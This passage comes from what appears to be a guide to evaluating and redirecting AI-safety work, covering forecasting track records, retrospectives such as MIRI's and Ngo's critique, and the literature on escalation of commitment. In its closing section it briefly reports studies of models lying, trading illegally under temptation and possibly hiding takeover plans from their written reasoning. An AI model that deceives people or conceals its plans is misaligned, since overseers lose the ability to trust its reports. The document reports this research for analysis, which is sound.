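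In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, Ngo argued that people should judge advisers by how well their past recommendations would have worked out, since exact probabilities often don't change what someone recommends. Someone who gives nanotechnology a 50% chance of arriving within a decade and someone who gives it 90% would probably both recommend preparing for it. Ngo credited Yudkowsky with getting people to start technical alignment work much earlier. Rohin Shah agreed that past recommendations would be the better signal if anyone could measure their quality well, but he thought this was extremely hard because organisations struggle to estimate even their own impact. People state many more beliefs than recommendations, so beliefs at least provide more data.

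Both points are sound, and they suit different purposes. Someone looking for neglected dangers should read people who have been early and right about important ideas, even if their probabilities were too extreme. A funder dividing money between several risks also needs accurate probabilities, because a 5% and a 99% chance of extinction can justify different budgets. Garfinkel's examples are a reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence but not to ignore his arguments.

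Hardly anyone has scored claims about which safety work helps. None of the tournament's 38 resolved questions or the survey's ten covered such claims. METR's short-term forecast about safety frameworks and the 2023 interpretability critique's prediction about deception both held up, but neither included a probability, and both concern early steps in a strategy. FutureSearch's forecasts for 18 safety organisations are more relevant because they concern costly uptake, but their deadline is the end of 2028. Sarma and colleagues likewise found that forecasters of advanced AI have too few resolved questions to check their calibration.

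### What a track record should change

Because nobody has measured how well skill at forecasting carries over to judging safety work, a funder has to try several assumptions. Suppose one adviser is a full standard deviation better than another at forecasting AI capabilities. If the correlation between the two skills is 0.2, the better forecaster has about a 56% chance of also being the better judge. If it is 0.5, the chance is about 66%. Either figure is a reason to give that adviser's opinion a little more weight, but not to let it decide a grant alone.

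A team's record of forecasting whether the assumptions its own plans depend on will hold is more directly useful. Suppose a team gave each of five unrelated assumptions an 80% chance of being true, and at least three turned out to be false. This would happen only about 6% of the time if 80% of such forecasts came true, but 50% of the time if only half did. A funder who had put the chance of such overconfidence at 20% should raise it to about 68%. The funder should then recalculate the team's chance of success using lower probabilities for its assumptions, and check whether any of the failed assumptions were on the critical path.

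Grantees have a reason to give high probabilities of success when they apply for money and to pick questions they are sure to get right. A funder can reduce both problems by writing some of the questions itself, asking an outsider to forecast the same ones, and checking the scores when the grant is up for renewal. It should reward accuracy, including accurate predictions of failure, because otherwise applicants will learn to promise only easy results.

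Pooling questions across teams would help most. If 20 teams each wrote ten questions a year, they would have 200 a year between them, although many would depend on the same AI progress. At least half of the questions should concern whether companies will use a method, whether it will survive an attack or whether it will change a decision, because almost no records of those judgements exist.

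## Running and reading retrospectives

A retrospective is a review of what a person, organisation or field got right and wrong. It examines their choices of work, which can be wrong even when their forecasts are good. It usually comes too late to save the project reviewed, but it is an early check on the next one, because people carry their habits of choosing work into it. A small team needs about a week for a retrospective, plus two or three days of an outsider's time.

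### Running a "what we got wrong" review

1. Someone who did not lead the project collects what people wrote at the time, such as plans, forecasts, minutes and messages. Nobody writes a history of the project until this is done.
2. The team lists the four or five decisions that used most of its time or money, including decisions that turned out well and decisions to carry on as before.
3. For each one, the team writes down what it knew, what it could have found out cheaply, and the best alternative it rejected.
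4. An outsider who doesn't know how things turned out grades each decision from those notes. Only then does the team add the outcomes.
5. The people named in the review, and at least one critic of the project, check the draft against the documents.
6. The team publishes the result, with what it will now do differently and who is responsible.

Naming the rejected alternative keeps the review specific. A reader can judge the decision in "we turned down a joint project so that we could publish first" but has nothing to judge in "we should have communicated better".

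Suppose the team that planned to test whether AI agents can attack power companies reviews its project in June 2028. The entries are invented.

| Decision | What the team knew | Alternative it rejected | Grade | Outcome | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the government institute before building anything | The institute might be building the same test | Start building at once | Sound | Good: no duplicated work | Nothing |
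| Keep building after neither company named a score that would hold back a release | The plan's own warning sign had appeared | Stop until one company named a score | Poor | Bad: the companies publish their scores and ignore them | The funder stops paying when a warning sign appears |
| Hire a contractor to write the hard tasks | The contractor had good references | Write them in-house | Sound | Bad: the tasks came three months late | Nothing |
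| Publish ten sample tasks without a security check | Criminals might use them | Share them only with testers | Poor | Good: nobody misused them | An outsider checks tasks before release |

A review that looked only at failures would have tightened the rules for hiring contractors and ignored the careless publication. The table also shows that the team's only serious strategic error was to keep building. The published review should open with that error, because readers will miss it in a long list of late deliveries and awkward hires.

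### Hindsight bias and flattering memories

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was foreseeable and was foreseen. In March 2027 the team in the example might have had a dozen worries. By 2028 the one about release decisions looks obvious, because it came true and everyone has forgotten the other eleven. The bias makes reasonable bets that failed look foolish and lucky ones look wise. The fourth step guards against this, because a grader who doesn't know the outcome can't be influenced by it.

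People also remember their own results too favorably. The economists David Huffman, Collin Raymond and Julia Shvets studied managers whose company repeatedly ranked them against one another, with large bonuses at stake, and told them how they had done each time. The managers predicted better results than they achieved and remembered their past results as better than they were. Those with the most inflated memories also tended to make the most overconfident predictions.

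This correlation doesn't prove that flattering memories caused the overconfidence. But the managers had much clearer and more frequent feedback than any safety team gets. If people misremember a ranking, they can easily misremember how sure they were about a research plan. The lawyers who changed their account of what they had been trying to achieve made a similar mistake.

Old documents have biases of their own. Grant applications overstate how confident the team was, and minutes may leave out doubts that people raised informally. Private forecasts and messages between colleagues are usually better evidence.

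### MIRI's changes of strategy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, has changed direction more often and more openly than most. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) listed its approaches since 2000.

| Period | Main strategy | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible | 3 years | Yudkowsky studied the alignment problem and decided that greater intelligence does not bring greater morality |
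| About 2006 to 2012 | Build communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning | 7 years | Not explained |
| 2013 to 2016 | Study "agent foundations", the theory of how an ideal reasoner would think and act, and help alignment research start elsewhere | 4 years | Not explained |
| 2017 to 2020 | Pursue new alignment research with much more engineering | 4 years | Its leaders lost hope in it |
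| 2021 to 2022 | Look for a better plan and publish background views | 2 years | The public and politicians began to take the risk seriously |
| From 2023 | Campaign for an international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI | | |

In December 2020 Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Few organisations have been so blunt about their central project, and MIRI acted on the assessment. But Soares didn't explain in the update what the researchers had found or what result would have restored his and Yudkowsky's hope. MIRI also kept this research private by default because it feared helping developers build stronger AI, so outsiders can't easily check his assessment.

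MIRI took more than two years to find a replacement, and it gives two reasons for choosing policy and public communication. It had become less hopeful about technical solutions, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, and more hopeful about politics, because the public response was better than it had expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week. The heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When MIRI's chief executive attended a forum at the US Senate, the majority leader opened it by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

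MIRI gave up its founding assumption after about three years because of an argument, and its 2017 research after four years because of its own results. It took about twenty years to stop seeing technical alignment as a better hope than politics, and it did so in response to events that everybody could see.

MIRI's delay in approaching politicians may have been a mistake. Until 2023 it aimed its outreach mostly at people who might do technical work, so it had little direct evidence of how politicians would react. A few dozen meetings with legislators in 2018 would have tested this with little effort. They might also have achieved nothing, since nobody could yet point to ChatGPT. MIRI doesn't say whether it considered such a test, so a reader can't tell whether staying with research was a poor decision or a sound one that turned out badly.

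The update does include a rejected alternative to the 2023 decision, in a footnote where staff member Lisa Thiergart disagrees with the new priorities. Thiergart wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research, especially technical work that could support regulation. Thiergart also expected more impact from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

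Those three years are almost over. Three American states have passed transparency laws, which may be more than Thiergart expected, but there is no international halt. The lack of a halt doesn't prove that MIRI chose badly, because MIRI wrote at the time that its policy work was very unlikely to succeed and that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. A better test is whether more technical work would have influenced the companies, but nobody has tried to measure that.

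One commenter on the update raised a different objection, that MIRI had read too much into its own failure. The commenter guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists once spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted. When a small group with similar assumptions fails, the problem may be very hard or the assumptions may be wrong. A review should consider both possibilities, preferably with help from someone who never shared the assumptions.

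### Strategic and operational admissions

Anthropic and Google DeepMind's interpretability team have also published reviews of their own work.

| Review | Operational errors admitted | Strategic errors admitted | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2024 update | None | A false founding assumption; a main research effort that largely failed | Policy and communications became a higher priority than research |
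| Anthropic on its safety policy, October 2024 | Late tests and missing techniques | None | It rewrote some of the rules it had broken |
| Anthropic on its safety policy, February 2026 | None of importance | Capability thresholds had not created agreement about risk | It dropped its commitment to pause and promised regular Risk Reports |
| Google DeepMind's interpretability team, 2025 | None of importance | It had worked on sparse autoencoders without tasks that could show whether they were useful | It now recommends proxy tasks and time limits |

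Anthropic's 2024 list is typical of what an organisation can admit without much discomfort. It discloses that some tests were late, but not whether the tests could ever have justified a pause. The 2026 review answers that larger question, and the answer also released the company from a promise that would have been expensive to keep. An admission that benefits the writer deserves more suspicion than one that harms the writer. MIRI's admission damaged its reputation as a research group, although it also helped MIRI explain its new direction to donors.

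MIRI's update also leaves out a possible harm. Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, whose fund then backed the company. Whether that was a mistake depends on what would have happened otherwise, but readers could expect an organisation that now wants to halt such companies to discuss it.

A review that lists only operational errors is a sign that the organisation is defensive, because most organisations that work for years on a problem as uncertain as AI risk will make at least one serious strategic mistake. As a made-up example, suppose 80% of reviews by frank organisations mention a strategic mistake, but only 20% of reviews by defensive ones do. A funder who thought an organisation equally likely to be frank or defensive should become 80% confident that it is defensive after reading a review that mentions none. The inference is weaker for a young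 organisation that has made only one or two large choices.

### What 17 experts thought the field got wrong

An organisation's review can't reveal a mistake that the whole field shares. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked each about the field's big mistakes.

| Mistake | Interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Too much reliance on theoretical arguments | 9 |
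| Too insular | 8 |
| Poor communication with the wider world | 6 |
| The existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which safety concerns helped to create | 5 |
| Too little independent thinking | 4 |
| Too close to those companies | 3 |
| Neglect of policy and the public | 3 |
| Calling for a pause | 3, with 1 in favour of a pause |

These figures are minimums because McLean did not raise every theme with everyone. The eight people who didn't mention theory may well have agreed with the nine who did. The 17 were not a random sample, but even if they had been, nine out of 17 would be compatible with about 31% to 74% of the field, and five out of 17 with about 13% to 53%. These ranges overlap too much to rank the mistakes, so the table is better used as a list of things to investigate.

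People who raised the same theme sometimes wanted opposite remedies. Four of those worried about communication thought some voices, such as Yudkowsky's, were too extreme or strange, while David Krueger thought the field was too afraid to say plainly that AI might take over. Some who called the field insular wanted closer ties with academia, and others wanted to work with people who study AI's present harms. Ajeya Cotra criticised groups such as MIRI for secrecy, arguing that research nobody else sees gets little useful feedback.

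Nobody from MIRI took part because the staff McLean invited were unavailable, and several interviewees criticised the organisation in its absence. Everyone McLean asked was also at least somewhat convinced that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, so they were unlikely to say that the field was working on the wrong danger.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic made the best defence of MIRI by judging its decision separately from the outcome. When MIRI did much of its theoretical work, he said, there were no highly capable general models to experiment on, so theory was the best option available. A reader of the interviews replied that researchers could have looked for weaknesses in superhuman Go programs soon after an open one appeared in 2017, and that such work later proved fruitful. If that is right, Hubinger's defence holds for MIRI's early years but not for the late 2010s.

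Interviewees also tended to name mistakes that the field was already correcting, which are easier to admit than ones it is still making. Those who criticised overly theoretical research mostly meant past work, and MIRI turned to policy while the interviews were under way. The more uncomfortable criticism, that safety concerns had helped create the companies racing to build advanced AI, became the centre of the next large review.

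### Ngo's case against the field

Richard Ngo worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI before turning to agent foundations. In August 2026 he began a series of essays on what had gone wrong in alignment research. He describes the field's plan as advancing alignment faster than capabilities, and argues in *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) that its leading researchers mostly did the opposite.

At OpenAI, Dario Amodei pushed for larger language models partly on the grounds that safety researchers needed them. Colleagues justified WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly by saying that looking things up would make it more honest. ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code, and a researcher on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

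DeepMind had shown little interest in language models until Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher, arrived from OpenAI. He helped start its first large language model in 2020, then led work on a chatbot that was important for the later Gemini models. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general language assistant, a forerunner of Claude, as a way of tackling alignment directly.

People from the safety field were therefore central to developing ChatGPT-like systems at all three companies. Each could say that somebody else would build one anyway, but that person was most likely to be another safety researcher making the same argument. Like the two funders in the earlier example, each can claim to have changed nothing, although together they caused the result.

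Ngo also criticises the "overhang" argument that unused potential, such as a large stock of computer chips, can lead to sudden and dangerous progress later. On this view, faster progress now can be safer because it uses up the potential gradually. Ngo objects that people applied the argument to whichever input they wanted to speed up, and each time assumed that something else would hold AI back.

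Ngo concludes that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals should not be trusted with great power, nor should a community that fails to hold them to account. He does not claim to know that faster AI progress was bad for the world. He includes himself in the criticism, writing that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI and that he once downvoted a critical post for fear of alienating the company.

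The series has strengths as a retrospective. Ngo names people, decisions and arguments, and he quotes what Paul Christiano wrote about overhangs. But he published it without showing it to most of the people it discusses, and readers soon found problems. He had criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back a paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI had delayed that paper for about six months, and Ngo withdrew the claim.

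Another commenter recalled that Yudkowsky, one of the field's most severe critics, had praised OpenAI's work on human feedback at the time. Ngo said this made him slightly more inclined to think that the work had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight. A third person then pointed out that the praise was for a follow-up paper, and mainly for its measurement of how the method breaks down when pushed too far. The praise is therefore weaker evidence in favor of the original work than it first seemed, but searching for such records before publication would have made the essay fairer.

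The evidence is weakest on motives. Ngo doesn't remember how, or whether, the ChatGPT team justified the launch on safety grounds, and he infers much of the self-deception from how poor the arguments look to him now. A former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team wrote in the discussion that they had argued against the safety case for WebGPT at the time. If so, the objection was available to the people making the decision. But this is also a memory from years later, and a message written at the time would be much stronger evidence.

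### The replies to Ngo

Some readers offered a simpler explanation than self-deception, which is that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment. Any group that worked on both would then have made more progress on capabilities, however honest its members were. Warnings about powerful AI would also have attracted people who wanted to build it. This explains the result without assuming bad faith, but it doesn't fully excuse the decisions. If researchers could have seen that capabilities were easier to advance, they had a reason to avoid work that advanced both.

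Others doubted that a better alternative existed. They argued that Google Brain, Facebook and many universities would have kept improving AI without any safety researchers, and the people in charge might have cared less about the risk. One commenter thought that the safety community had sped up AI progress by two to four years at most. But another thought that if the people who joined Anthropic had refused to work on capabilities, many could have staffed independent groups like METR or larger safety teams at other companies. Alignment research might then be further ahead for any given level of AI, although fewer people worried about the risk would have influence inside a leading company.

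Wei Dai, whose essay on legible problems appears earlier, objected that MIRI's plans had been no better. He argued that MIRI had intended to build a self-improving AI with a small team, so a funder who gave it more money in 2016 would have been paying for that. His evidence is a former employee's account and a plan from around 2013, which as far as he can find MIRI did not clearly withdraw until much later. Holly Elmore similarly told McLean that MIRI never gave up the goal of building such an AI. Ngo answered that MIRI's plan began with theory, so it could fail without doing much damage. That is a good distinction and fits what happened, but it only defends MIRI's caution and doesn't show that MIRI was right about what a small team could achieve.

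Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to supervise AI systems, gave the most useful reply. He accepted that alignment research had made AI more commercially valuable in many of the cases Ngo lists, and found the overhang arguments bad or half-baked in retrospect. He also said he would have made the same choices as Christiano. He wanted a proper account of the benefits. Today's models do far less damage than they could, write out reasoning that people can read, and can help with work that has no clear right answer. Marks thinks that choosing language models, and making them safer, contributed to all of this.

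Ngo replied that most of the good news was luck. Marks agreed that luck had played a large part and that a review should separate it from the effects of safety work, but neither had a way to do so.

People disagree about how much alignment research has achieved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of McLean's interviewees, left his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, who directs a British government research programme, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. If they are right, Ngo has greatly underestimated the benefits. Transformer argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved, and the incidents later in 2026 support that view.

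### What the two sides agree on

| Question | Common ground | What divides them |
|---|---|---|
| Did safety researchers speed up AI? | Yes, and they helped to build the first chatbots at all three companies | By how much, and whether others would have done it soon after |
| Did safety gain? | Some things have gone better than people feared | How much of that was luck |
| Were the arguments good? | Reasoning about counterfactuals is difficult, and people often rationalise | Whether these particular people were rationalising |
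| Was there a better route? | Research outside the companies was possible | Whether it would have achieved more than influence inside them |
| What should a review judge? | Both consequences and honesty matter | Ngo puts trustworthiness first; his critics want costs weighed against benefits |

Few people dispute who built what. Evidence on luck and timing would do more to resolve the remaining disagreements than further detail about the history of ChatGPT, which would change few minds.

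One participant in the discussion offered data from *Safetywashing*, a study they had co-written. It found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it tested correlated closely with models' general capabilities. This supports Ngo's claim that the line between safety and capabilities research had blurred. It doesn't show that safety researchers caused the gains in capability, because a model that is better at everything will also do better on many safety tests.

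Ngo proposes a stricter rule for the future. Others should assume that people who defend their work with counterfactuals nobody can check are rationalising, unless those people have shown a lot of integrity, for instance by publicly criticising an employer. A critic replied that this would rule out too many good plans, since almost any plan depends on guesses about what would otherwise happen. The rule would also be hard to apply fairly, because people are quicker to see integrity in those who agree with them. A milder rule seems better, where people may rely on such a guess if they write down beforehand both the guess and what would prove it wrong.

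Marks also showed how a retrospective can bear on a present decision. He reduced Ngo's case to an argument about his own career. The argument is that Marks follows roughly the same policy as Christiano and others did, that their work made things worse, and that he should therefore change his policy. Marks accepted every part except the claim that their work made things worse, and promised not to argue that this time would be different.

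Suppose that work like Ngo's has a 60% chance of being misdirected if the earlier work did more harm than good, and a 15% chance if it did not. For a reader who thinks net harm is 50% likely, similar work today then has about a 38% chance of being misdirected. For a reader who thinks net harm is 20% likely, the chance is 24%. Ngo's essay is a good reason to move towards the higher figure, but only as far as it raises the reader's estimate of net harm, which Ngo says he can't judge reliably.

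### Who publishes retrospectives

People write most freely about a strategy after they have left it. Christiano defended his work on human feedback and Ngo began his series after they had left OpenAI, and MIRI reviewed its research while explaining why it was doing something else. Several of McLean's interviewees pointed out that researchers still at AI companies have a financial interest in their employer's success and sign contracts that limit what they can say, in some cases for life.

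Informal pressure also matters. In the discussion of Ngo's essay, a former member of DeepMind's policy and communications staff recalled that the company closely reviewed public statements around 2018 and blocked or edited those that might cause controversy. They also recalled that when researchers were asked about existential risk, staff steered them towards talking about benefits. The former staff member says this improved over time, but still felt too cautious to say more.

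Ngo complains that almost none of the other people who shaped the field, including Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, have published a proper retrospective. This is slightly unfair to Karnofsky, who accepted responsibility for the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing. But that concerned only one policy, and his years of grantmaking probably affected the field more.

People who decided against doing something are the least visible in a retrospective. Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, says its members discussed several ideas in early 2023 for making language models more capable, such as giving them space to think before answering, but wrote nothing about them to avoid speeding up AI. The group got almost no credit for this, and for some years it struggled to keep staff and raise money. Marks made the related point that the effects of acting are easier to see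 than the effects of holding back, so retrospectives tend to favour action.

One reader suggested that researchers publish a hash of each idea they withhold. A hash is a short code that lets them prove later what they wrote without revealing it now. Another reader answered that showing an idea was good would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments, which few people will do for an idea they have decided not to use. The method would still suit ordinary strategic decisions, where a team could seal a one-page note on each plan it rejects, with its reasons and a forecast, and open it at the next review.

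Published retrospectives come mainly from people who have changed their minds, left their jobs or need to explain a new direction. A funder can get a fairer sample by including the cost of a review in every grant, asking both departing and current staff, and promising that an honest account of a strategic mistake will not by itself reduce the next grant.

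## Deciding whether to redirect the work

The checks rarely all agree. A team may fail a test, find no serious problems in a pre-mortem and receive a hostile review, and it still has to decide how many people should work on the project next quarter. Combining the results takes about a day if the team wrote them down as they arrived.

### Combining the signs

In a hypothetical case, six people are developing a way to read a model's goals from its internal activity. Their funder starts with a 30% probability that the work is misdirected. The method then fails to find goals that another group trained into some test models. The funder thinks this failure is four times as likely if the work is misdirected as if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 4. No company tries the method within a year, which the funder gives a ratio of 1.5. An outside reviewer also criticizes the plan, but the funder gives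 this a ratio of only 1.2 because most plans are criticized.

The funder converts 30% to odds of 0.43 and multiplies by each ratio in turn.

| Sign | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability of misdirection | Probability if the funder had started at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.43 | 30% | 10% |
| Failed test | 4 | 1.71 | 63% | 31% |
| No uptake | 1.5 | 2.57 | 72% | 40% |
| Hostile review | 1.2 | 3.09 | 76% | 44% |

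Two people can agree about every sign and still disagree about whether the work is probably misdirected, because they started with different probabilities. They should compare those starting probabilities before they argue about the evidence.

Favourable results go into the same calculation. Suppose the team's pre-mortem left no serious objection unanswered after a month. With the percentages guessed earlier for pre-mortems, that result has a ratio of 0.625 and would lower the 76% to 66%.

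### Signs that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios works only if each sign adds new information. Suppose companies ignored the method because they had read about the failed test. Of 100 projects like this one, 30 are misdirected and 70 are sound. If 80% of the misdirected projects and 20% of the sound ones fail the test, 24 misdirected projects and 14 sound ones will have failed. If companies never try a method that has failed, all 38 of these projects will also lack uptake. Misdirected projects still make up 24 of the 38, or 63%, so the lack of uptake adds no information. If the reviewer's main complaint was also the failed test, the funder's estimate should stay close to 63% instead of rising to 76%.

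For each new sign, the funder should ask how much more likely it is if the work is misdirected than if it isn't, given the evidence already counted. Often it is hardly more likely.

The warning signs may share a cause other than misdirection. For example, a bug in the team's code could make a sound method fail its test, discourage companies from using it and annoy the reviewer. In that case, the team should fix the bug and repeat the test before anyone changes the project's direction.

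The same problem affects safety measures. Developers increasingly combine several alignment techniques because no single one guarantees safety. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether those techniques fail independently or together. If they fail together, using five may protect people little better than using one.

### The costs of each error, and the options in between

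If a funder abandons a sound line of research, it loses the next year's results, the people who understood the work take other jobs, and outsiders may assume that the idea failed. If the funder continues an unsound line, companies may come to rely on a method that doesn't work.

Redirecting researchers can also reduce the impact of their work. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) analysed millions of papers and patents in *The pivot penalty in research* and found that the impact of new research falls steeply the further researchers move from their earlier work. Some of them may have moved because their old work was going badly, so the move itself may not cause the whole drop. But a funder shouldn't expect a redirected team to be fully productive from the first month, and should look for a better problem close to what the team already knows.

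Suppose a year of the team's work is worth 100 units if it is sound and nothing if it is misdirected. The next-best project would be worth 50 units, after subtracting what is lost in switching. If two of the six people stayed on the current work, they could produce half of what the whole team would, while the other four produced 40 units on the new project.

| Option | Expected value at 10% chance of misdirection | At 44% | At 76% | At 90% |
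|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all six on the project | 90 | 56 | 24 | 10 |
| Keep two and move four | 85 | 68 | 52 | 45 |
| Move all six | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Keeping a small group is the best option whenever the probability of misdirection is between 20% and 80%. This funder therefore doesn't need to settle whether the right figure is 44%, 63% or 76%.

The conclusion depends on the two people being unusually productive. If output were proportional to staff, splitting the team would never beat the better of the other two options. Two people may also achieve nothing if the project needs six different specialists.

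The answer also changes if misdirected work does harm. For example, a company might trust a monitor that misses attacks. Suppose a misdirected project does 50 units of harm with the full team and 25 with two people. Keeping two people is then best only if the probability that the project is misdirected is between about 13% and 53%. At 76%, the funder should move everyone.

If the small group stays, it should first run a second test with different models and a different task, so that the same fault can't spoil both results. If this test is as informative as the first, another failure would raise the probability from 76% to 93%, and the funder should close the project. A pass would lower it to 44%, and the two people could carry on. A test isn't worth running if the funder would make the same decision whatever the result.

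Handing the work over makes sense when the idea may be sound but this team is the wrong one to pursue it, perhaps because another group has better access to the latest models. The team should pass on a record of its failed attempts along with its code. The handover might take one person only a month, and it keeps the idea available.

### Why people continue for too long

The table leaves out the money the team has already spent, because no decision can recover it. People tend to count it anyway, which can lead to escalation of commitment, where they continue a failing course of action because of what they have already put into it. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* combined 20 experiments and found that past spending had a large effect on people's willingness to continue, especially in computing projects.

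Responsibility for the original decision also affects whether people continue. Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, had people play a card game based on poker for real money. In some rounds the players made the early bets themselves, and in others the computer made them. Players were more likely to keep betting, and so to stay in too long, if they had made the early bets. They were more likely to give up too early if the computer had made them. The founder of a safety project may therefore continue it too long, while a newcomer who takes it over may abandon it too early.

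The stakes were much higher in *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997), which followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that changes in senior management predicted write-offs of bad loans. Write-offs did not predict changes in management, which makes it less likely that the old managers had lost their jobs because of the bad loans.

*The Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending During A Crisis* (Tantri, 2025) had a better comparison. India's government-controlled banks make their chief executives retire at 60, so 11 of the 27 banks changed leaders during the 2008 financial crisis for reasons unrelated to performance. In any given quarter, those banks were about 29% less likely than the others to lend to weak borrowers. Auditors later found that banks whose leaders had stayed were hiding larger losses. However, new leaders of banks short of capital also put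 off admitting losses, because doing so could have threatened the bank. Similarly, a new project lead whose salary depends on the project may be no more candid than the old one.

### Separating the person who starts from the person who reviews

The bank studies support giving the decision to somebody who didn't start the project, but an experiment with managers found a weaker effect. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions*, asked 123 employees of an engineering firm to imagine that it had spent $60,000 pursuing a sale it would probably lose. They could stop, or risk another $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering everything. Stopping was the better choice, since continuing meant an expected loss of $80,000.

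| Who approved the original spending | Feedback on that decision | Chose to continue |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Good judgement | 21 of 31 |
| The participant | Poor judgement | 9 of 29 |
| A predecessor | Good judgement | 11 of 28 |
| A predecessor | Poor judgement | 15 of 30 |

Overall, half of those responsible for the original spending continued, compared with 45% of the others. Barton and colleagues concluded that an organisation might do better to keep the original manager and give blunt feedback. The result is too weak to support that conclusion, because the decision was imaginary and the wording of the options changed along with the feedback. Some participants could "save" $40,000, while others had to "accept a loss" of $60,000. The evidence from the Indian banks is stronger because it comes from real lending decisions.

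The finding about feedback also seems to conflict with *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992). The most effective remedies in that study included making failure less threatening and setting minimum targets that would trigger a change of policy if missed. The two studies may be compatible, because Barton's reassuring feedback praised the original decision, and the people responsible for it then saw less risk in continuing. A funder could instead reassure the team about their jobs, by promising a year's salary whatever happens to the project, and tell them plainly that the method failed.

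A minimum target works best if an outsider sets or approves it, since a team can easily choose one it is sure to reach. The evidence for holding people accountable for how they make decisions is weaker, because the entry *Deescalation strategies* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists a failed attempt to reproduce the effect Simonson and Staw reported.

The prospect of a new reviewer may help even before that person arrives. *Information and incentives inside the firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010) studied a bank that regularly reassigned its loan officers. When officers expected somebody else to take over a borrower, their reports were more accurate and contained more bad news. But *Costs of Job Rotation* warns that rotation can make people work less hard if nobody can tell whether they or their successors caused a bad result. That is a serious risk in research, where much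 of what people know is hard to verify, so it is safer to rotate the reviewers than the researchers.

The reviewer should be someone who wouldn't lose a salary or gain the project's staff if it closed. The founder should still write the best case for continuing, because a reviewer with no attachment to the project may give up on it too soon.

### Two readings of the same alignment results

In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso (writing as agarriga) gives the evidence behind his decision to leave safety work, though he says he isn't fully convinced that today's tools will be enough. He observes that models have become better at doing what developers intend, even as developers have trained them more and more. In a test that tempted a model to trade illegally, clear instructions pushed its misconduct rate close to 0% or 100%. In another experiment, training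 against a lie detector cut lying from 25% to 5%.

He anticipates the objection that these models are too weak to take over. He answers that they are also too weak to keep a takeover plan out of their written reasoning, and that nobody has seen one there. He would rather work on problems such as animal suffering, bioterrorism and the risk that one person gains permanent power.

Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* accepts that current models are mostly well aligned but draws the opposite conclusion. Researchers can still check today's models directly, and the misbehaviour they have found was easy to detect. The hard part will be overseeing systems whose work people can't understand.

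Hubinger had earlier estimated the danger from several sources. He cut his estimate for models becoming misaligned while learning to predict text from 5–10% to 1–5%, because much larger models had given people a chance to see it happen. He was still most worried about training models on long tasks, such as running a business, because developers had done little of it. He had earlier put that danger at 20–25%. This is a good way to update a plan, because he lowered the estimate that the new evidence tested and left the other largely alone.

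The disagreement is mostly about how much more likely today's good behaviour would be if current methods will suffice than if they won't. Suppose it was 90% likely if they will. If it was only 30% likely otherwise, someone who began at 50% should now be 75% confident in those methods. If it was 80% likely otherwise, because weak models would behave well in either case, that person should be only 53% confident. Garriga-Alonso's examples may also share a cause, such as models being too weak to deceive people well, so he can't treat them as independent support. The incidents later in 2026 count against his optimism, but people noticed them, so they are only weak evidence about misalignment that models could hide.

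Both sides have a personal stake. Garriga-Alonso warns that people exaggerate the problem they work on, and the three researchers Transformer quotes disagreeing with him all do alignment work. But Garriga-Alonso has just left the field, so he also has a decision to justify.

Even if people agreed about the risk, they would still have to decide who should leave. David Dalrymple has lowered his estimate, but he still puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty or more. Ryan Greenblatt thinks that political will, international coordination and much more safety work could reduce the risk from misalignment to 7%, so the amount of effort matters. *How hard a problem is alignment* guesses that the field has done 10–20% of the work and calls for the field's growth rate to more than double.

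Garriga-Alonso's and Hubinger's positions both suggest that one more researcher fixing easily detected faults would add little, so a funder can act on that without knowing who is right. Existing tools are enough for those faults if Garriga-Alonso is right, while if Hubinger is right, developers can probably handle them and the researcher would be more useful on the hard problems. The 2026 incidents weaken this conclusion somewhat, since developers had clearly not fixed every visible fault. But companies have commercial reasons to fix such faults, so a charity can consider other work first.

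### A review calendar

| When | Checks to run | Who decides | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first hire | Feedback table, route to impact, counterfactual estimate, pre-mortem, outside critics; write the first test, its stopping rule and a starting probability of misdirection | Funder and team lead | Whether to start, and on what |
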